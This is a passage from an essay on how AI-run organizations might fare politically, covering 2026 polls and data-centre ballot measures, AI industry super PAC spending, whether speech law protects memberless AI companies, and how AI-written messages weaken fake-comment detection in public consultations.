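Most Americans don't start out sympathetic to AI. In a March 2026 University of Pennsylvania survey, cited in Tusk Ventures' *For AI, the Worm Has Turned*, 17% expected AI to have a positive impact and 42% a negative one. Tusk Ventures, an investment firm whose founder helped run Uber's early political campaigns, now warns AI companies that donations and attack advertisements will not be "nearly enough" to stop regulation. In a June 2026 poll of registered voters, cited in Brakel's *Should AIs be people too?* (2026), 77% said AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights.

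On 3 November 2026, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved 27 measures against development, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and defeated 13 that favoured it. Six local votes earlier in the year also went against data centres. Ohio held 21 of the November votes, and 71% of Ohioans polled in October wanted a temporary ban on new construction, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

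These results are weaker evidence about AI services than they look, because nobody has yet asked voters to give up an AI service they use every day. Someone can vote against a local data centre and keep using ChatGPT, which runs just as well from another county. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility bills and pollution. Like a scooter on the pavement, a data centre bothers people who don't use it. Nine of the 40 measures were also non-binding, and opponents were most likely to get a vote in places where they were already strong.

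An online organization run by AI would have no building for neighbours to oppose. But it would probably suffer from the general dislike of AI, and a rival or a union could use that dislike against it.

### Money from the AI industry

AI companies and their investors have tried to make up for this with political donations. Leading the Future, a network of political committees modeled on the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state rules. Its donors include the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, according to the radio station WYSU (2026).

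AI committees spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side. Leading the Future still gained little, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

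After that race, the committees mostly avoided close contests. Shortly before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Among those races, Leading the Future spent the most on supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the committees' spending on Graham at $4.8 million, while *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million.

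Republicans did badly across the country, so the money didn't necessarily cost Graham the seat. Still, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Such money may work better in private, where a donor can ask for a clause in a bill that few voters will read about. A small AI-run business couldn't afford either approach without a rich owner or many allies.

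### Whether speech law would protect an AI-run company

American companies have a constitutional right to spend money on politics. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on independent election spending by corporations, holding that the government can't suppress political speech just because the speaker is a corporation. Companies still can't donate directly to federal candidates, and Congress can require them to disclose their spending.

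If people own an AI-run company, this protection probably covers it. The owners could say they are speaking through the company and using software to choose the words, as they might use an advertising agency. The memberless company that Bayern proposed is a harder case because the court in *Citizens United* defended the rights of citizens and "associations of citizens", and a company with no members isn't an association of anyone. But the court has also relied on the public's interest in hearing speech, whatever its source, and that interest doesn't depend on the speaker being human.

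In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a platform that leaves content decisions to AI is making a human choice that the First Amendment protects. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida refused to hold that the company's chatbot output was speech. Neither judge was considering election spending, so it remains unsettled whether a company with no members has a right to spend money on elections.

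Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who attacked Argentina's plan for automated companies, has warned that such rights could lead to successful corporations "lobbying politicians, suing you in court, and there is no human behind". Brakel, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, quotes this warning and adds that AI systems can be copied. Thousands of almost identical companies could then each file comments and lawsuits, including lawsuits against rules that require them to label their messages as AI-generated.

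The law could still identify human owners and hold them liable, as the A-corp proposal would. That answers Harari's worry about lawsuits better than his worry about lobbying, because lobbying is legal and liability does little to limit it. A register of owners would at least let legislators see when 1,000 companies opposing a bill all belong to one person.

### Faked support

People were faking public support on a large scale before language models could write convincing letters. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced more than 8.5 million comments for $4.2 million, or about 50 cents each. Many used the names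 of real people who knew nothing about them. A 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal used software to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names.

Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, tried to find out what the public really thought by setting aside form letters and duplicates. Of the about 800,000 comments that remained, 99.7% opposed the repeal. The FCC repealed the rule anyway. Agencies are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes, so the fake comments may not have changed the result, but they gave officials an easy reason to ignore the genuine ones.

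Singel's method depended on fake messages resembling each other, but AI can now word each one differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 computer-written comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all comments, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency and withdrew his comments. In a larger experiment, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 e-mails to 7,132 state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. The response rate for GPT-3's e-mails was less than two percentage points below the rate for the students' e-mails.

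In 2025 Southern California's air-quality regulator received more than 20,000 e-mails against rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters. The e-mails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-assisted campaigns. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written anything. Most of the senders may still have been real people who agreed with messages that software had drafted. The board narrowly rejected the rules, but nobody has established how much the e-mails influenced the vote.

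### When messages become cheap

Officials pay attention to messages partly because writing one takes effort, so messages are weaker evidence of public support when AI removes that effort. As a hypothetical example, suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a new service has strong local support. A service with strong support has a 90% chance of producing 10,000 messages, and one without it has a 5% chance. After receiving 10,000 messages, the official should be about 95% confident that the support is real. If AI raises the 5% chance to 80%, the same messages should raise the official's confidence only from 50% to about 53%.

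An honest organization suffers as much as a dishonest one, because its customers' messages look the same as fakes. Each organization has little reason to hold back, since it gains from its own campaign but shares the loss of trust with everyone else. Uber benefited from running its e-mail campaigns when thousands of messages in a few days were still unusual.

Officials could respond by checking that each sender is a real constituent, which would stop letters sent under invented names but not letters that software wrote for real people. They could also give more weight to actions that still take time and effort, such as attending a hearing or explaining in person how a rule would affect one's income. That would favour taxi drivers and hotel workers, whose unions can fill a council chamber. An AI-run organization could match that turnout only if enough people were willing to spend an evening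 supporting it.
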